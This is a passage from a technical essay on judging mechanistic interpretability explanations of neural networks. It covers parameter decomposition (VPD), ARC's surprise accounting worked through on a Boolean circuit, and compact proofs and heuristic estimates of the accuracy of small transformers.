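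They found the same kind of gaming in transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input. The best transcoders trained on the model's final output raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had been trained with clean inputs at every layer. When each one received inputs containing the errors of the layers before it, the increase was about 3, while VPD's stayed in the same range as before. A single fidelity score would not show that the transcoders had learned to do well under one testing procedure.

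VPD does much worse under a determined search for harmful combinations that leave the supposedly necessary subcomponents untouched. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most 10.8.

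They reply that complete robustness is too much to ask. A network that packs many circuits into few neurons gets a little interference from every idle circuit, and a search can line up all the interference in one direction, as in the example with 10,000 components. To make this harder, their evaluation applies the same combination to a whole batch of texts, so the search can't tailor it to a single text. This is reasonable, but they admit that they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until someone does, such a score means little without the number of search steps, and two decompositions can be compared only at the same number of steps.

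### The bits nobody counts

The code length leaves out the components themselves, for the reason Ayonrinde and colleagues gave for leaving out the dictionary. By the published sizes, the 10,000 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers and describe 28 million weights, so the full set may be no shorter than the network. The saving is that someone studying one token has to look at only 205 subcomponents, which contain at most 0.8 million numbers, about 3% of the number of weights.

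Specifying which 205 are active also takes many bits, about 2,700 per token at 13.3 bits per name. The next token can be sent in under 16 bits, so this is a hopeless way to compress the model's behaviour. It makes sense only as a description of how the model arrives at its output.

Alternatively, the predictor can select the subcomponents. In VPD the predictor is a transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the original language model has. It takes the original model's activations as input, so that model has to run first. The loss has no term for the predictor's size or for the computation needed to run both models.

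The VPD loss doesn't measure errors in bits either. A two-part code counts bits of error and bits of explanation equally, but the VPD loss has five terms, each multiplied by a coefficient that the researchers set by hand, so its total is not a code length. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short account of the computation, because the components still interact in the network's nonlinear steps. They say they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

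### Pieces that split, merge or change with the seed

APD worked only within a narrow range of settings. On a hand-built network, small changes ruined the result, and Braun and colleagues say the example they show is cherry-picked. SPD was less sensitive to its settings, although its results on the deeper toy networks still depended on the random seed. The penalty on importance remains one of VPD's most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active.

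Setting the penalty too high in SPD also broke the rank-50 block into roughly one piece per function, although the method was meant to prevent such splitting. A LessWrong post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, traces this to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances. The splitting largely disappeared once the bug was fixed. A further test suggests that VPD doesn't split components just because more subcomponents are available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the 10,000 above). With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

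The opposite failure, merging unrelated circuits into one subcomponent, is harder to rule out. Two circuits that are never active together can sometimes fit into one rank-one subcomponent, and separating them then doesn't shorten the description under the formula. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to have two functions, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. They added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent active half the time than for two active a quarter of the time each. They justify this in terms of bits by arguing that a frequently used component has to be stored more precisely, but they chose the penalty largely by trial and error.

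The result also depends on how subcomponents are grouped into larger components. VPD's grouping method uses a code length much like the one above, and the VPD paper reports that α wasn't tuned carefully. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, kept the decomposition fixed and changed only the similarity measure used for grouping. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on output gradients would best recover a toy network's known mechanisms, but a measure of which subcomponents are active together did better.

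Different random seeds also give different decompositions. Between two VPD runs on the same language model, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that they care more about whether a decomposition survives ablation than whether it matches across seeds. They may be right, since many circuits fit even the tiny XOR network, but if so, a short code length can't show that someone has found the network's own parts.

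A reader of the LessWrong post raised a more basic worry, that the method relies on components being inactive most of the time, while the circuits that matter most for safety might be active on nearly every token. One author replied that VPD can find components that are almost always active, citing a pair that directs attention to the previous token, both active on more than 96% of tokens. The author conceded that the method would have trouble telling circuits apart if many in one layer were active on every token.

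## Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

A parameter decomposition can list the components that matter on an input without accounting for why the output comes out as it does. Surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton introduced in a June 2024 post for ARC, scores an explanation by how surprising a behaviour is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

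Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is also its code length. The first term counts the surprise of the coincidences the explanation relies on, such as two parts of a network matching when they could easily have differed. A coincidence that follows from one already counted adds nothing. The second term measures how surprising the behaviour would still be to someone who knew only the explanation. ARC compares the total to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

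### Four explanations of one circuit

ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with 8 inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed into two trees, each with seven gates in layers of four, two and one, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees. Some of the wires also have NOT gates on them. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

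With no explanation, each output could just as well have been FALSE. That is 1 bit per input, or 256 bits in total.

An explanation can start with the fact that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. If the outputs of the two trees are independent and each is TRUE half the time, an OR gate outputs FALSE only a quarter of the time. Each TRUE then has log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits of surprise. This adds up to 106.25 bits over 256 inputs, and including the 1 bit for the explanation brings the total to 107.25 bits.

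The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top tree has a matching wire in the bottom tree. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits of surprise, for a total of 16 with the OR gate.

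Because of this pattern, matching gates in the first layer receive opposite values, which have a correlation of −1. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If they are the same kind, their outputs agree half the time. Someone who hasn't looked at the gates should treat both cases as equally likely, so the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again in each of the next two layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both wires into that gate are FALSE is 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or 0.21875, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17 bits.

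Finally, every AND gate in one tree matches an OR gate in the other. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom tree always computes the opposite of the top tree. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, and the output is no longer surprising.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
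|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of all gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

ARC hopes for an automatic search that would run while the network itself is training, with the choice of "same" or "different" for each pair among its adjustable parameters. Judging by this circuit, such a search could be hard. The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Describing just the part of it that concerns the first four inputs takes 8 bits and saves 7.6, and describing the AND and OR pattern alone takes 7 bits and saves nothing. A search that adds one observation at a time and keeps only improvements would stop at the final OR gate, with a score of 107.25.

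### When to stop looking

ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimization behind the behaviour to judge whether a better explanation is likely to exist. A one-in-2^k choice among the alternatives counts as k bits of optimization. Someone who picks the best of 2^k random circuits can expect a coincidence worth about k bits, but not many more. If the total surprise is far greater than the optimization, the explanation has probably missed a common cause behind some of the coincidences. If the two numbers match, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation.

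The number is known for this circuit because Hilton built it. He randomly chose the seven gates of the top tree and whether to put a NOT gate on each of its 14 wires. He then copied the tree, negated the copy with De Morgan's laws, and joined the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape involves 45 binary choices, one for each of its 15 gates and 30 wires. The pattern leaves 22 of them free: Hilton's 21 random choices, and whether to put NOT gates on both wires into the final gate, which doesn't affect the output. It fixes the other 23, so one random circuit in 2^23, or about 8.4 million, has the pattern.

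Hilton concludes that there is no more structure to exploit, unless the construction was accidentally redundant. It was redundant by the rules that the Alignment Research Center later used for neural networks in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks. Under those rules, rewriting a network as an exactly equivalent one adds no surprise if the rewriting doesn't depend on the weights. The same kind of step works on the circuit, because De Morgan's laws can move every NOT gate in any such circuit down to the inputs. This leaves eight pairs of wires to compare instead of 15, so the explanation takes 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 bits.

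The trees don't even have to be exact opposites, as long as each pair of matching gates contains at least one OR. Suppose at least one wire in every matching pair of inputs is TRUE. Two OR gates then can't both output FALSE. If an AND gate outputs FALSE, one of its inputs is FALSE, so the matching input to the OR gate is TRUE and the OR gate outputs TRUE. A random pair of gates contains an OR with probability 3/4, so each pair adds 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1, and the total falls to about 12 bits.

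So an explanation can match the bits of optimization without being the best one. Hilton's construction selected for more than the behaviour required, and the 23-bit explanation includes the excess.

The rule also depends on how the circuit was produced. Roughly one in twenty random circuits of this shape always outputs TRUE, often for simpler reasons, such as an input and its negation both reaching the output through OR gates alone. (Two matching parts of the trees are complementary if, on every input, at least one of them is TRUE. If parts in one layer are complementary with probability t, those in the next are complementary with probability t/2 + t²/4. Starting from ½ at the inputs, three layers give 0.098, and the final gate is an OR half the time, which gives about 0.049.) Drawing random circuits until one always output TRUE would therefore take about 20 draws, or 4.3 bits of optimization.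 If Hilton's circuit had been found this way, 23 bits would be far too many under the rule, although the circuit and the explanation would be the same.

Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization went into a trained network. AlgZoo gives the number of bits in the weights as an upper bound, because training can only produce networks that the weights can represent. ARC calls an explanation a "full understanding" when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization, and thinks its 40-bit explanation of a network with ten weights plausibly qualifies.

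The upper bound is already useful for ruling out explanations. For the network that checks three of its 20 inputs, the lookup table is far longer than the weights, a clear sign under the rule that researchers should look for a better explanation.

When a network has memorised facts, the rule can favour a lookup table. Suppose a network has learned which of 16 departments each of 1,000 employees works in, and the company assigned the departments at random. Each correct answer has 4 bits of surprise, so a lookup table scores 4,000 bits. The probability of getting every answer right by chance is 1 in 2^4,000, which matches the table's score, so the search for a shorter explanation can stop. But if the first letter of the surname determines the department, and the network has learned to use it, a table listing the department for each of the 26 letters scores 104 bits, and the employee table is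 far longer than necessary.

In the random case, having no explanation scores 4,000 bits, the same as a lookup table. This seems right if there is nothing to understand. For a similar reason, the best explanation need not be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC wouldn't expect to do better than treating its outputs as random.

### Why MDL would choose another circuit

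Surprise accounting closely resembles a two-part code, and a reader of the post asked how it differs from MDL. Hilton replied that the two have the same basic motivation but address different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting has to explain a given circuit. If the dataset is the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, MDL would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE, or something like "x₁ OR NOT x₁" if the circuit had to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. That would be an excellent summary of the data, but it wouldn't explain why the circuit with 15 gates outputs TRUE on every input.

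The methods also count a pattern in the circuit in opposite ways. If someone uses MDL to describe the gates themselves, the full pattern shortens the description from 45 bits to 22, plus whatever it takes to state the pattern. Surprise accounting adds those 23 bits to the total, because they measure how unlikely a random circuit is to have the pattern. Including them is worthwhile only because the pattern removes 256 bits of surprise about the outputs.

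This prevents someone from cheating by just stating the outputs. The sentence "The circuit always outputs TRUE" is very short and predicts every output correctly, but it still leaves 256 bits of surprise to explain because it doesn't derive any of the outputs from the gates.

### Choosing the reference class

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate counts as only 1 bit. One bit is enough to choose between AND and OR, but specifying which of the 15 gates it is would take another 3.9 bits. Hilton answered that the 1-bit figure depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only these two kinds of gate. The post implicitly compares the circuit with a reference class in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has a NOT gate with probability 1/2.

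The score depends on the class of gates considered possible. A two-input gate assigns an output to each of the four combinations of TRUE and FALSE, so there are 16 possible gates. If all 16 are equally likely, the final OR gate adds 4 bits, and so does each of the seven matches between gates. The NOT pattern still adds 15, so the full explanation now totals 47 bits instead of 23.

The choice of class can also bring the total down to 0 bits. If the alternatives are only circuits that join a random tree to its own negation with an OR gate, every one of them has the full pattern, so noticing it isn't surprising. A description language with a built-in symbol for Hilton's circuit has a similar effect, because it can describe the whole circuit in a bit or two. Both are versions of Grünwald's code that encodes the observed sequence as "1".

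Hilton acknowledged that the arbitrary reference class is an obstacle to formalising surprise accounting, and said that a forthcoming paper would explore the problem but leave its core unresolved. He also wanted to allow explanations that use other reference classes, combine several, or rest on subjective expectations that don't correspond to any precise set of probabilities.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar difficulty in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They study a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments someone gives it. A good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, and one way to make this precise is to require that the errors average zero over a distribution of similar problems. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to work, and say that perhaps its greatest limitation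 is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They would like a definition that needs no distribution, but haven't found one that satisfies them.

Kolmogorov complexity partly addresses this problem. By the invariance theorem, switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A language with Hilton's circuit built in can therefore give that circuit a short description, but it can't do so for every circuit. The advantage also disappears if the description must first define the new symbol in the old language.

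But the constant might be hundreds of bits, far more than the 23 at stake in the circuit. Also, no single constant covers all languages, so someone who chooses the language after seeing the network can still build in whatever they like.

The theorem also doesn't apply to reference classes like Hilton's, because they aren't general-purpose languages. Going from two kinds of gate to 16 adds 3 bits for every pair of gates, so the difference grows with the circuit. A reference class made up of the outputs of random programs would avoid this problem, because a short program can specify that all gates are ANDs or ORs. But the probabilities in such a class are uncomputable, as is the shortest program.

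### Selective arguments

An explanation can also mislead if its facts are selected badly, even when every step is correct. Christiano and colleagues use the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating anything, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. The true sum is 78. Each proof of one digit replaces a 4.5 with the real value, so the estimate reaches 78 once all 20 digits are proved. But if someone proves only the nine digits that are 5 or higher, which add up to 60, the estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 4.5, or 109.5, which is further from the true sum than 90 was.

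Surprise accounting would count about 3.3 bits for each proven digit, or 30 bits for an argument that makes the estimate worse. This helps rule out the argument during a search. But it wouldn't prevent a misleading argument from distorting the estimate if someone gives it to the estimator directly, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

### When nobody can try every input

The calculation for the circuit starts from the knowledge that all 256 outputs are TRUE. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so Hilton suggests using a random sample. If N sampled inputs to the circuit all give TRUE, the total is N bits with no explanation, 1 + 0.415N bits with the final OR gate, and 23 bits with the full pattern. The full pattern has the lowest total once the sample reaches 54 inputs, and it also predicts the outputs that nobody has sampled.

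The sample size affects how detailed the best explanation is, just as the number of tokens affected which autoencoder dictionary gave the shortest total description. For the circuit, 256 is a natural choice because there are 256 possible inputs. A network that takes decimal inputs has far too many possible inputs to count each as a separate case, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the second term.

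Safety researchers often want to know about behavior that a sample is unlikely to contain, such as a harmful output on fewer than one input in a million. Hilton suggests taking a claim that sampling supports, finding the explanation with the lowest total surprise, and using it to work out how likely the harmful output is. For the circuit, the explanation for "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" is probably the same 23-bit pattern, which proves that the output is TRUE on all inputs. Another option is to explain the network's average loss first and then adjust the explanation to focus on the rare cases.

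Both options work only if an explanation chosen for ordinary inputs also covers the rare ones. It does for the circuit, because one pattern accounts for all of its behavior. But a network could have a separate mechanism that acts on one input in a billion. A million samples would almost certainly include no such input, so leaving the mechanism out of the explanation wouldn't raise the score.

### Computation is free

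The formula doesn't count the computation needed to use an explanation. For example, a procedure could run a circuit on all its inputs and report only whether the output was always TRUE. The procedure adds no surprise because it is the same for every circuit, and the answer adds only 4.3 bits because one random circuit in twenty gives it. This total is lower than that of the 23-bit and 12-bit explanations, though the procedure offers no insight into the circuit. With 100 inputs instead of 8, the procedure would need about 10^30 runs, none of which would add to the total.

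The Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids this result by counting each of the 256 outputs as a separate coincidence. Its method assumes that quantities are independent until an explanation shows how they are connected. Long calculations often score badly under this method because every case they check adds bits of surprise. ARC notes that for networks much deeper than its smallest one, checking case by case would produce far more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

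The total surprise depends on the number of surprising results, which is only loosely related to the amount of computation. A calculation that takes a year and ends in one yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally likely beforehand, adds 1 bit, the same as simply reading the output of the final gate.

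## Proofs and estimates for a transformer that finds the largest number

Surprise accounting doesn't count computation, but a score based on proofs does. A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, and checking it takes much less work than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed grading an explanation by turning it into such a proof. The grade consists of the proof's length and its tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. ARC funded the work but concluded from it that proofs won't scale to large networks.

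### A network that copies the largest number

The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It is about as simple as a transformer can be, with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds and ran 102 proof strategies on them. The copies' average accuracy was 99.92%.

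At the last token, an attention head combines information from all the tokens so far, which here are the four numbers. It computes a score for each token, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies each token's contribution by its share and adds them up.

In these networks the score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, almost regardless of the last token. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If an input contains both 40 and 35, the 35 gets about 0.2% as much attention as the 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to. The direct path from the last token to the output hardly matters, and neither does anything that depends on the order of the numbers.

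### The price of a shorter proof

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. The explanation of the network guides the program's design. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the FLOPs the program uses, since the argument is short.

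| Proof | FLOPs | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force (run every input) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic (check combinations of three numbers) | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic (check combinations of two) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, approximating the attention scores and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, never multiplying out the attention weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| The same, and never multiplying out the direct path either | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

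The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The published FLOP count for brute force looks too high. At two FLOPs per weight for each of the four tokens, one run takes about 2¹⁶ FLOPs, and all 2²⁴ inputs take about 2⁴⁰. Even against this lower count, the cubic proof is more than 30,000 times shorter.

The last four proofs all take about 2 million FLOPs, to the nearest power of two. The lower ones avoid steps that would take a lot of compute in a bigger network, but this network has only 64 possible tokens and 32 activations per token. So at this size they lose more than half of the guarantee and save almost no compute.

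*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability, treats compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. But accuracy is measured in percentage points and simplicity in FLOPs, with no set way to convert between them, so one proof is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both. Surprise accounting, by contrast, measures both parts in bits and adds them.

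The cubic proof uses about as much compute as 512 runs of the network. If all 512 answers were correct, they would prove an accuracy of only 0.003%, because the network might fail on every other input. Running it on 512 random inputs would estimate the accuracy to within about 0.12 percentage points roughly two-thirds of the time. The cubic proof guarantees far more than 0.003%, so it must rely on structure in the weights, but the accuracy it guarantees is still 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy.

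### How one fact removes most of the cases

The cubic proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Roughly, the network does at least as well on a mixed input as on the worst of some simpler inputs made from the same numbers. Suppose the input is 30, 40, 35, 10. Gross and colleagues prove that the network answers correctly if it does so on certain simpler inputs, each containing at most three different numbers: the largest (40), the last (10) and one other (30 or 35). There are at most 64³, or 262,144, such combinations. For each one, the program takes into account how often the third number occurs and assumes the least favourable order.

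In a podcast interview, *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), lead author Jason Gross said that this step takes surprisingly little insight. One only has to know that the right answer comes from attending to a single token, and can treat everything else as error.

The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. If the largest number is 40, any number up to 35 gets so little attention that it hardly matters which one it is. The program picks a gap, say 5, and calculates the most harmful contribution any number from 0 to 35 could make. If the output is still 40 with that contribution, one check has covered 36 possible values of the third number. If not, the program counts all 36 as failures, including those the network gets right. The number of checks grows with the number of pairs (at most 4,096) instead of the number of triples.

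### Why small errors compound

A program that bounds parts of the network separately may combine worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's lead by 10 when the largest number is odd and raises the lead by 10 when that number is even, and another part does the reverse. The two effects always cancel, but the program will subtract 20 from the lead because it adds up each part's worst case.

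Gross and colleagues partly solved this problem. When a part depends mainly on a number that it shares with another part, they average it over its other inputs and add this average to the other part before looking for the worst case. This raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

Random-looking leftovers are harder to bound. The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices and is very nearly rank one, with a main pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. Multiplying the matrices would confirm this, but the shortest proofs have to avoid that computation. They split each matrix into a main pattern and a leftover, then must bound the leftovers' combined effect.

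The sum of 32 random numbers, each +1 or −1, is typically about 5.7 in size but can reach 32. Multiplying four grids that are 32 numbers wide takes three rounds of such sums. If every entry in the grids is +1 or −1, a typical entry in the product is about 5.7³, or 181, in size, and the worst case is 32³, or 32,768. In the trained networks, the worst-case error was also orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

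Most of what the proof has to bound does nothing useful. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, but a proof still has to show that this part is harmless on every input. Gross compares this to an explanation of how a person grows that also has to go through every poison and show that nothing in the body acts like it.

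### Estimating the errors instead

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried approximating these errors instead of bounding them. The network has the same design but finds the largest of ten different numbers. Gabriel Wu estimates its soft accuracy, which is the average probability it assigns to the right answer. The estimator takes each possible largest number in turn:

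1. It computes from the weights how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for the others.
2. It estimates the largest number's share of the attention, assuming that the other nine scores are independent of one another.
3. It estimates the score of each possible output by adding up the contributions to it as if they were independent.
4. It converts these scores into a probability for the right answer.

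The final estimate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each number is the largest. To save computation, the estimator represents each distribution by ten numbers, the averages of its lowest tenth, second-lowest tenth, and so on.

The true soft accuracy was 0.99990 and the estimate was 0.99992. ARC contrasts this with the proofs, whose guarantees are much further from the true accuracy, although the tasks and accuracy measures differ somewhat. The estimates were less accurate for worse networks. Gabriel Wu made 100 of these by adding random noise to the weights, and the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten numbers per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so the coarse approximation may explain part of the error.

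The estimator takes about three seconds. In that time, an ordinary computer could run a network this small on well over 10,000 random inputs, so accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer the estimator to sampling.

An estimate can be too high or too low, with no guaranteed limit on the error. For example, the estimator treats the attention a number gets as independent of what the number contributes to the output, although both depend on the number. If the numbers that got the most attention also contributed most to wrong answers, the estimate would be too high until someone corrected it for this connection.

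ARC accepts this and calls such estimates "defeasible". It compares them to the best guess that one in ten digits of π is a 0, which nobody has proved. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure can make an estimate reliable. This particular estimate may not meet ARC's own standard, since Gabriel Wu strongly suspects that its total surprise is too high for a network of this size.

Neither a proof nor an estimate of average accuracy rules out rare failures. But the proofs are easier to adapt for that purpose, because they already include a worst-case calculation for each group of inputs. The same method can give some groups more weight, or require that none of them fails. Gross warns that the guarantee might then be much weaker.

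### Rival explanations of the same networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians use the word "group" for a set of operations that combine like this and can each be undone. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the combined one, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

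Two earlier teams disagreed about how such networks work. One thought the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other thought each neuron treats all the rearrangements in certain families alike, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place.

Wilson Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both teams had missed. The weights of each neuron come from a small set of points, and any rearrangement of the objects only makes these points trade places. For four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

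To test an explanation, they wrote a program that uses it to build an idealised network. With their own explanation, the idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once is enough to find the right answer's lead over the other answers on all 14,400 inputs. The program then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network as correct on an input only if the lead is larger than this bound.

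They trained 100 networks. The family explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for all of them, and the matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee either. Their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Its guarantee was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others.

When Wilson Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found two ways in which networks departed from the explanation. In the 55 networks with neither departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. That average is biased somewhat upward, because they looked for departures after seeing which guarantees had failed. But the failed guarantees led them to discover that they didn't understand those networks.

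A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. Here it means that Wilson Wu and colleagues couldn't derive the network's accuracy from the family pattern alone. The pattern is real, and the new explanation implies it. Turning an explanation into a proof also involves judgement, and they say some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too severe. The earlier team had tested the family explanation by altering parts of the network and observing the effect. Wilson Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the explanation can't be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

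### Beyond toy networks

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layer, the hardest kind of layer to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 59. It has a ReLU layer of 512 neurons. They found that this layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. The exact area would give the right answer, so it is enough to bound the error of the rectangles. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of weights and doesn't require running the network on all 3,481 inputs.

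The bounds are loose, though. Gross told Filan that rectangles that are too high offset those that are too low, and that nobody has explained why they balance so well.

Someone also has to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers at once. The proof carries a bound on the error from layer to layer:

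error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, the bound on an error from the start grows about a thousandfold, even if the real error shrinks. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the error terms were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, although the bounds for single ReLU layers were informative.

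Much of the new error comes from features that interact at the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Other recent work handles larger models by proving weaker guarantees. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) analyses models with up to about 2 billion weights, one layer at a time. It bounds how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can be from the part of the model it replaces when words in the input are swapped for synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. A search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers pretrained transformers, but only in a small neighbourhood around a given input. *BlockCert* (2025)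 uses a computer-checked theorem to combine error bounds for the blocks of a language model, but some of those bounds are measured on sample texts, so the guarantee doesn't cover every input.

Methods with stronger guarantees still work only on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably match a network over a whole region of inputs, but it relies on general-purpose verification software that can't yet handle the largest models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) also describes proof-based and verifier-based interpretability as working only on small models.

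ARC thinks this limit is permanent. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Better proof search wouldn't help if no short proof exists.

Gross replies that nothing so far looks like a fundamental obstacle, but doesn't expect compact proofs about today's deployed models. Gross proposes changing the models instead. Further training could suppress noise that has no function. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, and one could arrange those circuits systematically so that a calculation using little compute can bound how much they overlap. Gross expects this to be very difficult, and worth doing only where the stakes are extremely high. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a similar approach on a small scale,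 designing or modifying transformers so that a computer can check claims about their circuits.

The two sides agree about existing large networks, and the results so far support that view. They disagree about whether a network could be both provable and good enough to use, which nobody can judge from toy examples. As a compromise, Gross suggests proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or estimates for the rest.

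### What a short proof has to contain

Gross calls the search for reasonably short proofs "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can succeed at it without understanding the network. As evidence, Gross and colleagues counted the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained, and found about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. They also found that, among proofs that treat the attention scores as rank one, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose scores were closer to rank one.

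But although a short proof has to exploit some regularity in the network, the understanding it gives can be shallow. Gross says that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, and the paper acknowledges that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. For a large language model, showing that the model treats two capitalisations of a word alike could slightly shorten the brute-force proof. Gross expects that most existing explanations with more content than this would make the bound useless.

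Scores based on proofs are much harder to game than the other scores. Using an exact copy of the network as the explanation gives only the brute-force proof, which is too long to earn credit for being short. The explanation "It computes the maximum" proves nothing about these particular weights. In the study of rearrangements, the program must return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so including a claim of high accuracy in the explanation can't raise the score.

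This matters most when a computer searches through many explanations. If the search keeps the highest of a million estimates, that estimate is probably too high, because the search selects for errors that happen to point upwards. Valid lower bounds avoid this problem, since the highest of them is still valid. Gabriel Wu guarded against this bias in the estimates by leaving few choices open and not using the results to decide how to modify the estimator. That works for one careful researcher, but an automatic search uses the results at every step.

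Counting only the program's FLOPs leaves a loophole. A program could contain a copy of one network's weights, return 99.92% if it receives exactly those weights, and return 0% otherwise. This program would be valid for all networks and very fast, but the argument that it is valid would have to include the full brute-force check. The score therefore also has to count the argument's length whenever the argument isn't short.

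## The matching sampling principle

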